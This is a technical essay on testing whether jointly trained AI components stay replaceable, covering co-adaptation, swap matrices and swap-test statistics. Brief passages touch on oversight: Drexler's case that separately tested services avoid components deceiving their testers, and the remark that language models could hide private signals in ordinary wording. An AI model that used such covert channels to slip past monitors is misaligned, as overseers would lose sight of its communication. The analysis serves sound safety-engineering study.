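# Testing whether jointly trained AI components can still be replaced one at a time

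## Components, interfaces and what it means to be replaceable

Many AI systems are built from several parts. A chatbot that answers questions about a company's documents usually contains a retriever, which finds relevant passages, and a language model, which reads them and writes the answer. A coding assistant adds tools for searching files and running programs. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) calls these compound AI systems and describes each one by its language models, its other parts and the design that connects them. Here, a component is a part with its own inputs and outputs that someone could in principle replace. An interface is the channel through which one component sends numbers, text or tool calls to another.

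Engineers can train the parts of a system together, adjusting all of them at once to raise the score of the final output. Parts trained this way may depend on each other in ways that aren't in any description of the interface, so it takes an experiment to find out whether one can be replaced in practice. The obvious test is to swap one part for another and see whether the system still works.

The running example is a small robot. A camera module takes in an image and outputs an object's position as three numbers, in metres, measured from the base of the robot's arm. A controller reads the three numbers and moves the arm to grasp the object.

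### Training apart, in sequence and together

Suppose both components are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable parameters. Training changes those parameters step by step to improve some score.

With separate training, one team photographs objects at measured positions and adjusts the camera module until its position estimates are close to the measurements. Another team feeds true positions to the controller, perhaps from a simulator, and adjusts it until the arm grasps reliably. The two networks exchange no data until someone connects them.

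Training in sequence starts the same way, with the camera module. The engineers then freeze it and train the controller on its actual reports, including the errors. If the camera module places every object a centimetre too near, the controller can learn to reach a centimetre further than reported. The controller now depends on this particular camera module, but the camera module does not depend on the controller, because it was still trained to match tape measurements.

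Joint training changes two or more components together to improve a score on the final output. Write C for the camera module, K for the controller, x for the image, z = C(x) for the three numbers, a = K(z) for the motor commands and J(C, K) for the average grasping score. Separate training of the camera module shrinks the gap between z and the true position p. Joint training raises J over C and K at once, and p drops out of the objective. In the simplest version, by the chain rule, the correction to the camera module's parameters θ is the product

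∂J/∂a · ∂a/∂z · ∂z/∂θ

and no factor in it compares z with p. Engineers can put the comparison back by adding a penalty for position error, at the price of a second objective that may pull against the first.

*End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2015) describes a real counterpart of this robot, a two-armed PR2 controlled by a network of about 92,000 parameters that was trained to turn camera images into motor torques. The network's vision layers reduce each image to a set of feature points, which are locations in the picture that the later layers use to steer the arm. It is hard to pass corrections back through a physical robot, so the team alternated between two steps. They first found good arm movements with a method that was given the objects' positions, then trained the network to reproduce those movements from images.

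In two of their comparisons, the team first trained the vision layers to predict the target's location, then trained the controller. In one, the controller received the predicted location, which is close to the running example. In the other, it received the feature points from the same vision layers. The table gives success rates at the target positions used in training, over 18 to 45 trials per task.

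| Task | In sequence, predicted location | In sequence, feature points | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger on a rack | 55.6% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Block into a shape-sorting cube | 0% | 70.4% | 96.3% |
| Toy hammer under a nail | 8.9% | 62.2% | 91.1% |
| Cap onto a bottle | not reported | 55.6% | 88.9% |

The jump from 0% to 96.3% on the cube combines the effects of two changes. The predicted location was accurate only to about a centimetre, on tasks that often allowed a few millimetres, so much of the failure in the first column comes from a narrow and noisy interface. The second and third columns share one architecture and differ in whether the vision layers kept learning with the rest. Letting them do so adds about 26 percentage points on the cube, which is still a strong reason to train jointly.

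Levine and colleagues also found that, after joint training, the vision layers picked out a distinctly different set of feature points, with more on the target and the arm and fewer on the background. On the bottle task, the location predictor had marked only the bottle's right edge, while the jointly trained network marked both sides and the cap. This is evidence that joint training changed what crossed the interface, but it doesn't measure how much performance would drop if a component were swapped.

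### Format and meaning

An interface contract states the format and meaning of the data that crosses an interface, and any replacement component must follow it. For the robot, the format is a list of three numbers, and the meaning is that they give the object's true position in metres. A few lines of code can enforce the format by rejecting a list of four numbers or a word where a number should be. To check the meaning, someone has to measure where the object is.

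A component can therefore send messages in the right format but with the wrong meaning. Suppose that after joint training the camera module reports every object 2 cm to the left of where it is, and the controller always reaches 2 cm to the right of the position it receives. The two errors cancel, so the arm grasps objects correctly, and every message is a well-formed list of three plausible numbers. If an engineer then installs a better camera module, accurate to the millimetre, the arm will miss by 2 cm every time.

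The offset is one case of something general. Let T be any reversible rewriting of the three numbers: a shift, a change of units, a swap of two axes. Replace C with a module that applies T to its report, and K with a controller that undoes T before acting. For every image,

K(T⁻¹(T(C(x)))) = K(C(x)),

so the arm makes the same movements and earns the same score. A score on grasping alone cannot tell metres from any of these private codes. In practice the starting point of training matters, and a vision network that began by predicting locations may stay near them, but nothing in the objective holds it there. The mutual fit that results goes by the name of co-adaptation.

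Software with no learned components can break a contract in the same way. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss of that spacecraft to a file of thruster data. The interface documentation required newton-seconds, but the ground software wrote pound-seconds, so the figures were too small by a factor of 4.45. The navigators followed the documentation and took them to be metric. The resulting errors were small but built up over the nine-month flight. The spacecraft was meant to pass 226 km above Mars on its first close approach; the later estimate was 57 km, and engineers considered 80 km the lowest survivable altitude. The contract was written and unambiguous, and multiplying the figures by a constant would have corrected them. Learned components seldom have contracts this clear or violations this easy to correct.

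### Why learned components rarely have a full specification

In software engineering, a specification determines whether an output is correct for any given input. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that machine-learned components have no such specification, and that this is almost inevitable because people use machine learning for tasks whose rules they cannot write down.

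They contrast this with tax software, in which one module computes income, another computes deductions, and a third prints the return. If the return is wrong, an engineer checks each module against the inputs it received to find the faulty one. Repairing a module never makes the whole less correct, although it may expose a bug elsewhere that the original bug had hidden.

Their next example is an image-captioning system that Nushi and colleagues studied in 2017. A visual detector scores which of 1,000 objects appear in a picture, a language model writes 500 plausible sentences from the detected words, and a ranker picks the sentence that best fits the picture. The system captioned one picture "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the picture contained no blender. The detector had reported a blender with low confidence, the language model had written an odd sentence about it, and the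 ranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. All three components performed somewhat badly, and no document specifies how much error was acceptable from each.

Correcting one component's output can also make the system's final output worse. For a picture of a teddy bear, the system wrote that the bear was sitting on a computer, which was not in the picture. The researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, deleting the computer and giving full confidence to everything actually present. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. Kästner and colleagues tentatively suggest that the corrected scores gave more weight to "glasses" and that the language model assigned a higher probability to a person in glasses than to a bear in glasses. They add that some models may learn to compensate for common mistakes in their inputs, in which case correcting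 the mistakes removes something the models relied on. The three captioning models were trained separately, so this much entanglement can arise without joint training.

Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that most real software has no proper specification either, but point out that engineers can in principle write one when a dispute arises. For a caption or a "plausible sentence", there may be no agreed standard to write down. Developers instead measure accuracy on a sample of cases, but knowing that a detector and a language model are each 95% accurate does not tell them how accurate the pair will be, because that depends on which cases each gets wrong and how the other handles them.

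In the robot example, anyone can measure a position, but "the true position in metres" does not specify which point on a mug counts as its position, how old the report may be when it arrives, or what the module should send when a hand blocks the view. In *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, Schuler discusses the same gap between a perception module and a rule-based planner. The unstated assumptions there include freshness, the meaning of labels and calibration (whether reports given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten). A new model can keep the same data format and still make different errors from the old one. Schuler proposes writing such assumptions into the contract and monitoring them in operation. A monitor can check a timestamp immediately, but it needs statistics over many cases to check calibration. Schuler has so far set out only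 a framework and an evaluation plan, so how well the remedy works is unknown.

### Three grades of replaceability

Because this contract is so incomplete, "replaceable" needs a more exact definition. The new component is called the donor, C′, and ε is the largest drop in score that the user will tolerate.

A *drop-in replacement* works without an adapter or any retraining of the other components: J(C′, K) ≥ J(C, K) − ε. A second camera module that also reports true positions in metres should pass if the controller uses the numbers as positions. It fails with the controller that has the 2 cm habit.

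*Replacement through an adapter* leaves the donor and the controller unchanged and puts a small translator A between them. The condition becomes J(A∘C′, K) ≥ J(C, K) − ε, where A∘C′ means that the donor's report passes through A before reaching the controller. If the donor reports centimetres and the controller expects metres, A divides by 100. If the donor measures from the camera instead of the arm's base, A applies a rotation and a shift, which can be described with twelve numbers. The adapter must be small because a large enough one could do the camera module's work itself.

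*Replacement only after retraining* covers donors that fail in both those ways but succeed once the other parts are retrained around them, meaning that some new controller K′ satisfies J(C′, K′) ≥ J(C, K) − ε. For example, joint training might have led the original camera module to raise its height figure by 3 mm whenever an object looked slippery, and the controller to grip harder in response. A donor that reports only accurate heights doesn't send this signal, and an adapter that receives only the donor's three numbers cannot restore it. The controller has to learn to work without the signal, perhaps by gripping everything harder.

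The conditions are nested, because a drop-in replacement is the adapter case with an adapter that does nothing, and a controller with enough capacity can itself do what any adapter does. If no amount of retraining restores the score, the donor is probably worse at the job, and its failure is weak evidence of how tightly the original parts were coupled. The grade also applies only to a particular donor, tolerance and set of test conditions, so a claim like "the camera module is replaceable" is incomplete without them.

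Different experiments measure different grades of replaceability. Plain swap tests and cross-play, in which agents work with partners from other training runs, measure drop-in replacement. Model stitching, which joins two networks through a small trained layer, measures replacement through an adapter. Experimenters measure the remaining grade by retraining the other parts around the donor and comparing scores. Probes of what crosses the interface, and of whether a component does its assigned job, help explain why a replacement reached the grade it did.

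### Why replaceability matters

The everyday reason for making components replaceable is maintenance. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, cite Sculley and colleagues' phrase about machine-learning systems, "changing anything changes everything". An update to one part shifts the inputs of the next, and the engineers must test the whole system again. Schuler and colleagues propose explicit, versioned contracts between learned parts, so that a part can change while its contract stays fixed and only its immediate surroundings need new tests. They also observe that interfaces between neural modules are often statistical and may need extra alignment after a replacement, which in the terms above means an adapter or some retraining. The paper is an architectural argument and reports no swap experiments.

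Auditing and fault-finding depend on the same property. An inspector who tests the camera module against a tape measure learns something about the robot only if the controller treats the module's output as positions. In the 2 cm case, the inspector would fail both components even though the robot works, and a technician who corrected only one of them would break the robot.

The most ambitious use of the idea is in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Much of the earlier writing on advanced AI had pictured a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. Drexler proposed that very capable AI could instead take the form of many task-focused services, including the development of new services, with no such agent at the centre. Part of his case for safety is that developers could test components separately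 and reuse the stable ones in new systems (his examples include vision and motion planning), without having to consider whether a part of a larger agent had an incentive to deceive its testers. They could also limit what a component passes on by controlling what information it receives, since it cannot pass on what it does not have, however it encodes its messages. This guarantee holds, but it covers only information that the component lacks. A camera module receives the whole image, so it could pass on much more than a position.

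*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), an early response that followed several conversations with Drexler, treats his ideas as important but doubts many of his conclusions. Drexler's own report acknowledges that if training whole systems end to end on a final score proved the best route to very broad abilities, the functions inside them might not be identifiable or separable, so nobody could test them one by one. He expects otherwise, because a broad system serves many ends with no single score to train on, and because a component trained in depth for general use will cope better with rare cases, such as a child chasing a ball into the road. He also allows that components can be distinct and yet deeply integrated in their algorithms and representations. Such a system would look the same on an engineer's diagram as one whose parts can easily be removed separately.

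## Co-adaptation and how to put a number on it

Co-adaptation is the part of a system's performance that exists only because its particular components trained with each other. The robot whose two 2 cm errors cancel succeeds entirely because of co-adaptation. Training the robot a second time and swapping a few components between the two versions will often reveal this, while a diagram of the robot or its grasping score would not.

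### Why the final score leaves the code open

As in the robot example, a sender can apply any invertible recoding T to its messages, and the score stays the same if the receiver undoes T. Training on the score alone therefore favors neither the original system nor the recoded one.

We can now swap parts between the two systems, where a is the component that sends messages and b is the one that reads them. The original a with the recoded b computes b(T⁻¹(a(x))), and the recoded a with the original b computes b(T(a(x))), so the recoding no longer cancels. Neither training run scored these combinations, so training did not optimize them to work.

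Suppose a sensor sends 0 or 1 to a brake controller. In one training run, 1 comes to mean "obstacle", and in another, 0 does. Each sensor scores 100% with its own controller. Swapping the sensors reduces the score to 0%, because the vehicle brakes on every clear road and drives into every obstacle. But if each run settles on its code by chance, half of all pairs of runs will use the same code, so a single swap could show nothing wrong. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the same odds for robots that learn to avoid collisions by swerving left or right: robots from independent training runs crash half the time. They also prove, for cooperative tasks in general, that consistently relabelling observations, actions and states leaves the expected score unchanged.

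With k symbols there are k! possible codes, or about 3.6 million for ten symbols. A reader using a randomly chosen code interprets on average one symbol in k correctly, which is no better than guessing. Continuous messages allow infinitely many codes. Suppose the camera module's last layer multiplies by a matrix W and the controller's first layer multiplies by V. Only the product VW affects the output, and (VM⁻¹)(MW) = VW for every invertible matrix M. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, penalizes some of these codes more than others. But the sum doesn't change when M is a rotation, so infinitely many codes have the same penalty.

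Two runs that start from the same pretrained camera module may still end up with compatible codes, which is one reason to measure the mismatch rather than assume it.

### Fixing the code

Adding a penalty for position error to the robot's training breaks the tie. With p as the object's true position, the loss becomes

L = L_task + λ · E‖a(x) − p‖²,

where E is the average over inputs and λ sets how much position errors count. A recoding leaves the first term alone but changes the second. If the reports were accurate, any T that moves them makes the total worse.

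Bagheri (2026), in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, tested this on eight small networks that learned to return the value stored under a queried key. The first part of each network passed four numbers to the second. Four networks trained only on the final answer, and the other four had an additional loss that compared the four numbers with a shared target. All eight scored 100% on their own. When Bagheri fed one network's numbers to the second part of another from the same group, the networks with the additional loss still scored 100%, but the others fell to 35.65%. The 64-point difference is a rough estimate because each group had only four networks, and its 95% interval runs from 28 to 100 points. The additional loss also gave its group more information to learn from, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a shared code from that of extra supervision.

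In a related experiment, Bagheri rotated the coordinates of the message in the same way for every network, and exchanges worked as well as before, so it didn't matter which code the networks shared. But exchanges failed for a fact that the additional loss didn't cover. When each message had to carry four independent facts and the loss covered only three, the exchanged networks decoded those three correctly 95% of the time and the fourth 26% of the time, where guessing would have given 25%. The messages still contained the fourth fact, since each network could recover it from its own messages.

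A text interface limits the codes that components can develop, but still leaves more than one possible. If both components start as language models that know English, they already use "left" in the same way. A system in which both had swapped "left" and "right" would still get a full score, but training would have to pass through worse performance to reach it, because changing only one component lowers the score. The protection therefore comes from the starting point and any penalty for drifting away from it. Discrete symbols alone don't provide it. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of networks on a game in which a speaker describes an object in up to ten symbols from an alphabet of ten, and a listener reconstructs it. The symbols had no meaning before training, so the networks could have settled on any relabelling of the alphabet. Even two fluent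 language models could pass private signals through the wording and order of ordinary sentences.

### The swap matrix and the interaction contrast

Suppose engineers train the robot twice, which gives them camera modules 1 and 2 and controllers 1 and 2. A swap matrix records the score of every combination.

| | Controller 1 | Controller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera module 1 | J11 | J12 |
| Camera module 2 | J21 | J22 |

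The interaction contrast adds the scores of the original pairs and subtracts those of the mixed pairs:

D = J11 + J22 − J12 − J21.

Half of D is the average score of the original pairs minus the average score of the mixed pairs, and it is usually easier to interpret than D. All scores in the table below are percentages.

| Case | J11 | J22 | J12 | J21 | D | D/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite one-bit codes | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
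| Strong mutual dependence | 90 | 88 | 40 | 42 | 96 | 48 |
| One pair merely weaker | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

When one pair is merely weaker than the other, swapping a component can lower the score without any co-adaptation. Installing camera module 2 in the first robot lowers the score from 90 to 80, and an engineer who tried only this swap might well blame co-adaptation. The opposite swap, installing camera module 1 in the second robot, raises the score from 70 to 80. Camera module 1 is therefore 10 points better with either controller, and controller 1 is 10 points better with either camera module.

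Such differences always cancel if they add up. Write each score as

Jij = μ + αi + βj + γij,

where μ is a baseline, αi the quality of camera module i, βj the quality of controller j, and γij whatever is peculiar to that combination. In D, every α and β appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and μ appears twice with each. What remains is γ11 + γ22 − γ12 − γ21.

In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a simulated two-armed robot that puts a peg in a hole, with separate neural controllers for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. They trained each controller four times from different random seeds, then exchanged the reaching controllers. One exchange cut a system's success from 71% to 17%, and the opposite exchange raised the other system's from 16% to 68%, because one reaching controller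 was excellent and the other poor. D is 16 + 71 − 68 − 17 = 2 points. At 100 trials per combination, chance alone would move D by about 8 points, so 2 is effectively zero, even though the drop to 17% on its own looks like severe co-adaptation.

With more than two runs, the average of the original pairs minus the average of all mixed pairs equals D/2 averaged over all pairs of runs. For the full four-by-four matrix, the averages are 34.25% and 34.5%, so the original pairs had no advantage, as expected for controllers that trained separately. Using several runs also makes the result less dependent on chance. With one-bit codes chosen at random, D is 200 for half of all pairs of runs and 0 for the rest.

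### Ceilings and scales

Differences in quality cancel only if they are additive on the scale in use, and in percentage points they often are not. Suppose a better camera module multiplies the odds of success by nine, and a better controller does the same. A robot with neither succeeds 50% of the time, a robot with one of them 90%, and a robot with both only 98.8%, because the success rate cannot exceed 100%. If run 1 produced the better camera module and run 2 the better controller, the original pairs both score 90% and the mixed pairs score 98.8% and 50%. D is then 31 points, even though no component suits one partner better than another. If one run had produced both better components, D would be −31 points.

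On the log-odds scale, which replaces a success rate q with ln(q/(1 − q)), each improvement adds ln 9, or about 2.2, and D is zero in both arrangements. Changing the scale can also make a zero D nonzero. For the pairs at 90 and 70 with mixed pairs at 80, D was exactly zero in percentage points but is 0.27 in log-odds.

A pipeline whose steps must all succeed calls for yet another scale. If the first step succeeds with probability p, the second with probability q, and the two are independent, the score is pq and

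D = (p1 − p2)(q1 − q2).

If run 1 succeeds at each step 95% of the time and run 2 succeeds 60% of the time, D is 12 points even without co-adaptation. Taking the logarithm of the score removes this interaction, but taking the log-odds does not.

The sign can also be negative. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one language model found a question in a long table and passed it to another to answer. Claude 3.5 found the questions reliably but made arithmetic mistakes, and Gemini 1.5 had the opposite problem. Each model did poorly when it filled both roles, but Claude followed by Gemini got every answer right. Their developers had never trained them together, so the pair's success came from complementary skills, not co-adaptation.

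Scores of 0% or 100% give almost no information about co-adaptation. On a simpler picking task, every controller that Qin and colleagues trained scored 100% when it ran the whole task alone, and on four other tasks all of them scored 0%. A matrix full of 100s gives D = 0 whether or not the parts depend on each other, and log-odds don't help because they are infinite at 0% and 100%. The experimenter needs a harder or easier test that produces scores between these limits.

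In the case of strong mutual dependence, camera module 1 scores higher than camera module 2 with controller 1 (90 against 42) but lower with controller 2 (40 against 88). Any change of scale that keeps higher scores higher preserves this reversal, so D stays positive. Chen and colleagues base their analysis on the assumption that such reversals don't occur, so the best model for one role remains the best whichever models fill the other roles. They acknowledge that this doesn't always hold. I would put more weight on a reversal than on a moderate value of D without one.

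### Other causes of a gap

A positive D can also arise when both camera modules satisfy the contract. For example, the first module's reports may be steady while the second's jitter by a few millimetres around the right position. Each controller has trained on only one kind of report and may do badly with the other. Strictly speaking, this is also co-adaptation, since each controller depends on its training partner, but the two robots share a code. Comparing the reports with measured positions distinguishes the two cases, because a private code causes a systematic error, whereas jitter averages out. If the cause is unfamiliar inputs, the remedy is to train each controller on reports from several camera modules.

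Retraining the receiver makes it familiar with the new component's output, but doesn't always restore the score. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) replaced a model that estimates depth from a pair of cameras with one that had a lower average error (1.21 instead of 1.28). They then retrained the car detector that used its output, but the detector's score still fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The new depth model was more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate beyond, where most of the cars were. These models had been trained separately, so the likely cause is a mismatch between what the depth model's score measured and what the detector needed.

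The score of one of their pedestrian detectors fell further, from 34.4 to 27.6, although the test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth model was better. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisy examples of distant pedestrians had made the detector harder to train. When they retrained it on nearby pedestrians only, it scored 34.2 with the new depth model and 30.5 with the old one. A drop that persists after retraining can therefore come from the receiver's training data rather than from a private code.

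Some dependence is intentional. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tools built for any agent from tools tuned on the outputs of one fixed agent. For example, a search tool might learn to supply the background that a particular language model lacks, while still returning relevant passages for other models. Suppose two tools tuned in this way each score 90 with their own agents and 80 with each other's, so that D is 20. Interpreting D also requires the score of a general-purpose tool with the same agents. If that score is 78, swapping the tools loses only points that tuning had added. If it is 88, tuning gained 2 points with one agent and lost 8 with the other, so it is a poor choice for anyone who expects to replace the agent.

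### Where the idea came from

In this literature, "co-adaptation" first referred to something that happens within a single network. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) addressed units that help only when several other specific units are present. Such combinations can fit the training examples closely but fail on new ones. The paper's remedy, dropout, omits each hidden unit with probability 0.5 each time the network processes a training example, so no unit can rely on another being present. At test time, the network uses all the units and halves their outgoing weights to compensate.

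Hinton and colleagues compared dropout to the theory that sex breaks up sets of co-adapted genes and so favours genes that work in many combinations. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network of this type was 160 errors. Dropout reduced it to about 130, and to about 110 when they also dropped a fifth of the input pixels. On photographs in 1,000 categories, the error rate fell from 48.6% to 42.4%. These results are good evidence that dropout reduces overfitting. The evidence that it does so by reducing co-adaptation was weaker. It was mainly that the first-layer features looked like simple pen strokes with dropout and were hard to interpret without it.

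*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) reported signs of co-adaptation between neighbouring layers. The researchers randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two halves of about 645,000 images each and trained an eight-layer network on each half. These networks classified 62.5% of test images correctly. The researchers then froze the first n layers of a network, replaced the layers above with randomly initialised ones, and trained those on the same images as before.

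Accuracy returned to its original level when the team kept one or two layers. When they kept three to six, it fell short, most clearly at four and five, even though the task and the data were unchanged. When they kept seven, it was back near the original level. The loss disappeared when the kept layers could learn along with the new ones. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the middle layers contained "fragile co-adapted features", and that the upper layers could not relearn this co-adaptation alone.

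Their main experiment moved the lower layers to a network for the other half of the categories, and accuracy fell there too. Most of the loss came from breaking up co-adapted layers when the cut was after layers three to five, and from features specific to the old categories when it was after layers six and seven. Without this control, all of the loss would have seemed to come from those specific features.

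The original upper layers scored 62.5% with the same frozen lower layers, but retraining failed to find them or any others that worked as well. The experiment therefore measured how hard it is to recover a good fit. If retraining fails in another system, that doesn't prove that no compatible component exists.

*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) reports experiments on a small trained network that classified handwritten digits. Giving any one layer new random weights reduced accuracy to chance, but resetting any layer except the first to the random weights it had before training reduced it only slightly. The other layers had apparently come to depend on those particular starting values, so a component can become hard to replace even if its own training contributed little.

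Later work has questioned the original account of dropout. Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, proved that dropout can produce negative weights even when the correct output is the sum of the inputs. They argue that this is a form of co-adaptation. *Understanding Dropout as an Optimization Trick* (2018) criticises earlier explanations for assuming that dropout prevents co-adaptation, and proposes that part of the benefit comes from easier optimisation.

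Rita and colleagues measured something closer to the supposed mechanism in their signalling game. With X as the object and M as the message, they showed that the training loss splits exactly into two parts:

L = H(X | M) + E[KL(ρ* ‖ ρ)].

The first part is how uncertain even the best possible listener would be about the object after reading the message. The second is the gap between that ideal listener's predictions, ρ*, and the actual listener's, ρ. The team estimated this gap by freezing the speaker and training a new listener from scratch. They call the gap the co-adaptation loss, but it moves in the opposite direction to D. Partners who share a perfect private code have a co-adaptation loss of zero and may have a very large D.

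During training, the co-adaptation loss shrank on the training objects but grew on new ones, so the partners' agreement was partly overfitted. When the team restarted the listener after every speaker update and stopped training it before it overfitted, the score on new objects rose from 0.58 to 0.95. Dropout in the listener raised the score only to 0.64 and did not measurably reduce the co-adaptation loss. But some mutual adjustment was useful. A speaker that ignored its listener's performance scored 15 points lower on new objects.

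Most large language models are now trained without dropout. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with and without it, and the models without it did better on language modelling, grammar and question answering. They explain that a model trained on its data only once hardly overfits. The models without dropout were also easier to edit with one of the two methods they tried for changing stored facts. They suggest this is because dropout, by limiting co-adaptation, spreads several copies of each fact through the network.

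Even where dropout works as Hinton and colleagues intended, it doesn't make parts of different networks interchangeable. Two networks can each tolerate the loss of half their units and still encode information in incompatible ways. Dropout removes every hidden unit with the same probability, so its objective doesn't change if the units in one layer are reordered and the connections to the next layer are reordered to match. Helmbold and Long prove that the objective also doesn't change when one layer's weights are multiplied by a constant and another's are divided by it.

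## Swap tests: replacing one component and holding the rest fixed

A swap test checks for drop-in replacement by exchanging one component, leaving the others unchanged, and subtracting the final score before the swap from the score after it. Most of the work is choosing the replacement and making sure nothing else has changed.

### Running the test

For the camera module of the robot, the procedure has four steps.

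1. Before running anything, the engineers choose one or more donors and fix the tolerance ε.
2. They freeze everything else. This means the controller's parameters, and also anything that could adapt unnoticed, such as running averages that the network updates during use or a rule that retries failed grasps.
3. They draw up a list of objects and starting positions, then run the original robot and the robot with the donor on the same list, with the same random seeds where possible.
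4. They record success or failure on every case and compare the two robots case by case.

Testers should also run the original robot twice, because many systems give different results on the same input. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest in which the language model Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items again. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but gave the same verdict both times on only 11 items. If someone had replaced the model between the two runs, all seven changed verdicts would have looked like effects of the swap.

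Robot scores can vary even more. Qin and colleagues, who built the simulated peg-in-hole robot, list the score of each unchanged system four times in their tables. One system scored 19%, 36%, 37% and 28% on the same 100 starting states, so a 15-point change after a swap would be hard to distinguish from this variation.

### Choosing the donor

Donors differ in what they share with the original, so the same drop in score can mean different things.

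| Donor | What it shares with the original | What the result can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Same component from another training run | Design, data and objective | Whether the runs settled on different private codes |
| Earlier version | Also much of its training history | Whether recent training changed what crosses the interface; a pass is weak evidence, since both versions may use the same code |
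| Independent build | Only the interface contract | Whether the contract is enough for someone who has seen nothing else |
| Hand-written reference | Only the contract, with behaviour that engineers can read | Which departure from the contract the system relied on; often weaker at the job |
| True answer | Only the contract, with no errors | Whether the system needs something other than correct content |

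For the robot, the true answer is the position that an engineer measures by hand and types in. No donor can do the stated job better, so a drop in performance cannot come from a poor replacement. With the controller that reaches 2 cm to the right, the arm will miss every time. But the drop may have other causes. The engineer may have measured to the handle of a mug when the contract refers to its centre, or the controller may work poorly with position reports that never jitter.

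Replacing a component's output with the true answers also shows how much that component limits the system. When Wu and colleagues gave the car detector true depths, it scored 68.06, compared with 39.91 using the original depth model's estimates. They retrained the detector after each change, so the higher score is the most that better depth estimates could achieve, not the result of replacing the depths without retraining.

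Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, studied a customer-service pipeline of four language-model calls, which rewrite the customer's request, make a plan, pick a tool (the router), and write the reply. They replaced each call's output in turn with a stronger model's answer, as an approximation of the true answer. A third model then graded the results on a failure index, where lower is better. Replacing the router's output lowered the index most, by an average of 1.018 over 500 tasks, compared with 0.357 to 0.817 for the other calls. However, the index adds up a penalty for every call, including the replaced one, so part of each gain is just the lower penalty on the stronger model's answer. For the reply writer, which comes last, that is the whole gain. A swap test needs a score that depends only on the outcome, such as whether the customer got the right refund.

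Using a stronger model as the router barely changed the index, and adding five worked corrections to the router's prompt made it worse, by 0.243 when the pipeline ran on GPT-4o mini and by 0.683 when it ran on Qwen3-32B. Yoon and Kim suggest that the later calls had adapted to the router's usual errors. But nobody had trained these calls together, and replacing the router's answers with near-perfect ones lowered the index by 2.007 on the test tasks, an improvement. That result gives no sign that the later calls needed the router's mistakes, although the replacement's own good score could hide some harm. A simpler explanation is that the five corrections, all severe cases of picking the wrong tool, led the router to choose worse tools in other cases.

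An engineer can also prepare a donor to behave like the component it replaces. In *SAT*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a team of three small language models one at a time. They proved that a lower bound on the team's performance still holds when a stronger model replaces one member and the others are not retrained. The proof requires that, in any situation, the new model's initial probability for each possible action differ from the old model's by no more than a set amount. In their experiments, replacing two of the three models with models twice the size raised the team's composite score by 10.4%. Preparing a donor this way is useful for upgrading a team, but it makes the swap a weaker test of separateness because the preparation may pass on habits specific to that team.

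### Controls

Engineers need to know how well the donor performs its own task. For a camera module, they can measure the error between the positions it outputs and the measured positions. Grasping can be expected to get worse when the donor is less accurate than the original. If the donor is more accurate and grasping still gets worse, a private code becomes a much better explanation.

Swap tests also need a deliberately broken donor, to check that the component matters. For the robot, a good broken donor replays the original camera module's reports from other, randomly chosen images. These reports have the right format and typical values but contain no information about the object on the table. If the arm still grasps the object, either the controller must be finding it some other way or every test object sits in the same place, and any donor would pass the test.

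Qin and colleagues added a door-opening task to their study. Two of their four systems opened the door at least 90% of the time whichever grasping controller they used, including two controllers that never succeeded on their own. The reaching controllers in both systems could open the door alone in at least 96.7% of attempts, so the grasping controller probably had little left to do. These successful swaps are therefore not evidence that the grasping controllers are interchangeable.

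A final check is to remove the original component and put it back using the same procedure as in the swap. If the score changes by more than the usual variation between runs, the fault is in the procedure. A common cause is a mismatch in image size or units.

### Comparing results case by case

Suppose the robot attempts 100 grasps with the original camera module and the same 100 with a donor.

| | Donor succeeds | Donor fails |
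|---|---|---|
| Original succeeds | 78 | 12 |
| Original fails | 3 | 7 |

The score falls from 90% to 81%. In 85 cases the two robots had the same result, so those cases don't favour either. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the 15 cases that changed. If the swap made no difference overall, each changed case would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 is

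p = 2 · [C(15,0) + C(15,1) + C(15,2) + C(15,3)] / 2¹⁵ = 0.035,

where C(15, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from 15. If someone had thrown away the pairing and compared 90 out of 100 with 81 out of 100 as separate samples, p would have been about 0.07.

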